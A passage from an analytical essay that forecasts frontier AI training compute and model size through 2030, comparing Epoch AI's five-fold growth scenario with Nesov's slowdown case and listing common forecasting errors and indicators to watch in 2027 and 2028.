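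The same method gives about 45 gigawatts for the 5-fold case, the top of Epoch AI's range. That case would also need the equivalent of about 170 million H100s, even at 40% utilisation for nine months. Epoch AI thought about 100 million might be available for the largest run, with a range of 20 to 400 million. So 5-fold growth until 2030 isn't impossible on these figures, but the supply of both power and chips would have to exceed Epoch AI's central estimates.

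Epoch AI's power estimate may be too low, though. Epoch AI expected all US datacentres to have about 30 gigawatts for AI in 2030, of which one developer might use 8 for a single run. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects that a leading AI company will have 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027 and 40 by the end of 2030, with roughly a quarter to a third going to pretraining.

Epoch AI kept the main conclusion in a later report, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which Google DeepMind commissioned. It argues that growth will probably continue through 2030 but will need infrastructure on an unprecedented scale.

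Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 under three scenarios. In the median scenario, compute grows 4.6-fold a year and the cluster costs $200 billion. In the conservative scenario, disappointing progress limits investment to $30 billion. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon, and the cluster costs $1 trillion.

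Epoch AI also predicts that 61, 235 or 528 notable models will have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, depending on the scenario. These counts matter for the size of the largest model because developers compete for the same chips and power, which a forecast for one developer can miss. When Epoch AI added up all the projected runs, the median and aggressive scenarios needed an unreasonable amount of power in 2030, so it lowered the investment it assumed in both.

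### The case for a slowdown

Training compute may grow more slowly once training runs stop getting longer, which Epoch AI expects to happen around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Without the 1.4-fold yearly gain from longer runs, compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold, unless developers add chips faster to compensate. If growth slowed to that rate from mid-2027, the best dense model of 2030 would have about 69 trillion parameters instead of 114 trillion.

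Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) argues that larger projects take longer to build. A developer can rent a thousand GPUs almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and building a datacentre takes one to two years. Beyond about $300 billion, the industry may need new chip factories, which take four to five years. Investors will probably pay for a tenfold increase and see what it earns before deciding on the next one, rather than pay for a thousandfold increase in one go.

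Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase adds about a year to this wait. OpenAI's stock of compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, which would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer waits would delay it to about 2035. Training runs could keep growing 5-fold a year for another year or two if developers used a larger share of their chips for training.

The article also gives reasons for doubt. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, for example, and the extra delay might be only four months per tenfold increase.

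Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) projects that growth in computing will slow after 2028 because spending cannot keep rising at its current pace. Computing speed rises about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year, from GPT-4's cluster in 2022 to the one planned at Abilene, Texas, for 2026. Price-performance improves about 1.4-fold a year, and higher spending accounts for the rest. The Abilene cluster costs $22–28 billion. At the same pace, its successors would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the first figure barely plausible and the second implausible. Once spending stops growing, only the gain in price-performance remains, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase between 2022 and 2028 would take another 22 years.

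A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* reached a somewhat faster rate by starting from chip production instead of money. If the area of chips produced grows 1.3-fold a year and speed per area grows 1.2-fold, compute grows 1.56-fold. Nesov agreed that about 1.55 was plausible. Another commenter worried that this was too high, because chipmakers pay for research out of sales. If spending on AI chips stops growing, the chips may improve more slowly.

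The argument depends on AI not earning enough to justify larger clusters, but so far it has earned a great deal. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compute spending is growing 3-fold a year at OpenAI and 4-fold at Anthropic, well above the 2.2-fold growth in the argument about lead times. With price-performance improving 1.4-fold a year, that spending can pay for 4.2 to 5.6 times as much compute each year, roughly enough to continue the 5-fold trend.

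But chip supply is growing more slowly than these budgets. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, an AI forecasting project, estimates that chip performance grows 1.35-fold a year and production 1.65-fold, for a combined 2.2-fold. It projects the equivalent of 100 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2027, fewer than a single run would need in 2030 in the 5-fold case. Revenue can help one developer outbid others for chips, but the industry as a whole can't keep expanding its computing power faster than factories can supply chips. The slowdown case is therefore more likely than the 5-fold case, though the slowdown may start later than mid-2027.

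The two sides disagree less about 2030 than about the years after it. Nesov's slowdown implies a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 and, with 1.4-fold annual growth, about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. Nesov's later *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* also forecasts 10²⁹ FLOP. This is half of what Epoch AI considers feasible, and it reduces the size of the best dense model from 41 trillion parameters to 29 trillion.

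The choice of design matters far more for total parameters. Nesov's 2030 model has 790 trillion parameters, while the 1-in-8 design used here would have about 130 trillion with the same compute. The difference comes from Nesov's assumption that one parameter in thirty is active, and from making the model about three times larger to cope with the shortage of text.

### Errors that ruin a projection

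The easiest mistake is to count a change of number format twice. Nvidia's claimed growth of 138% a year already includes the switch from FP16 to FP4, so a forecaster who uses that rate and then multiplies by four for FP4 training counts the switch twice. The usual sign of this mistake is a predicted speed for an existing chip that exceeds the maker's listed peak. Epoch AI's power estimate has a similar weakness, because its separate factor of two for FP8 is valid only if its trend in chip efficiency excludes earlier changes of format.

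Using growth in speed per chip instead of speed per dollar overstates how much compute a budget can buy. If spending grows 3.5-fold a year, multiplying by the 1.62-fold annual growth in speed per chip gives 5.7-fold annual growth in compute. The correct multiplier, the 1.41-fold growth in speed per dollar, gives 4.9-fold. After five years, the first projection is twice as large as the second. A forecaster can catch the mistake by multiplying the projected number of chips by their expected price and comparing the total with the budget.

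Treating total parameters as active ones produces much larger errors. Putting Kimi K2's 1.04 trillion total parameters into the 6*ND* formula gives about 10²⁶ FLOP, 32 times the correct figure. Estimates made this way often imply more chip-hours than the developer could have had.

Projecting a one-time gain forward is a harder mistake to notice, because the growth did happen for a while. Training runs that lasted 90 days in 2025 and became 1.4 times longer each year would last 16 months in 2030. Utilisation that started at 40% and rose by a factor of 1.1 a year would reach 64% over the same period. Writing out each input's final value, as well as its growth rate, usually reveals the mistake.

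A limit on one chip also doesn't limit a whole cluster. In 2023, Asterisk calculated that if memory bandwidth kept growing at its long-run pace and developers limited the time spent moving data, training compute could grow only 3-fold by 2030. Training compute grew about 24-fold from GPT-4 to Grok 4 alone. Asterisk had extended the trend for ordinary memory, but AI chips use much faster HBM, and each additional chip brings its own memory. Asterisk did note that faster memory and better software might overcome the limit.

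### What to look for in 2027 and 2028

A training run of around 10²⁸ FLOP by mid-2027 would rule out both cases with a fixed number of chips, since even the GPU trend reaches only 1.3 × 10²⁷ by then. The 5-fold and slowdown cases are identical until that point, but by the end of 2028 they reach 1.4 × 10²⁹ and 4.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, almost a threefold difference. Estimates of training compute for secretive developers are often off by more than that, so spending and construction will probably distinguish the two cases better than the training runs themselves.

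The size of the largest datacentre in January 2028 will be a good test of whether growth is slowing. According to Epoch AI, the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would rise from the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s in November 2026 to about 6 million in January 2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by then. If no larger site is running, the record will have grown only about 2.2-fold a year since November 2026, which would favour the slowdown case.

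Revenue should show earlier whether developers can keep paying. Another tripling would take OpenAI and Anthropic to more than $300 billion a year by August 2027. You and Bye caution that growth may already have slowed during 2026, and that the two companies count sales through cloud providers differently. If their revenue flattens while clusters costing $100 billion or more are under construction, Nesov's 1.4-fold growth becomes a more realistic assumption for the following years.

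The memory limit depends mainly on when Rubin racks, and then Kyber racks, arrive in large numbers. 聯合新聞網's *後黃仁勳時代 GPU平台推進出現雜音 輝達VR傳延後放量牽動台鏈* reports unconfirmed industry talk that a shortage of the newest HBM has pushed high-volume Rubin shipments into the first half of 2027. If Kyber ships in 2028 with 55 TB or more per rack, memory will hardly constrain the slowdown case. If Kyber is delayed again, developers that depend on Nvidia will have a strong reason to build models with fewer total parameters, even if they have the compute to train larger ones.
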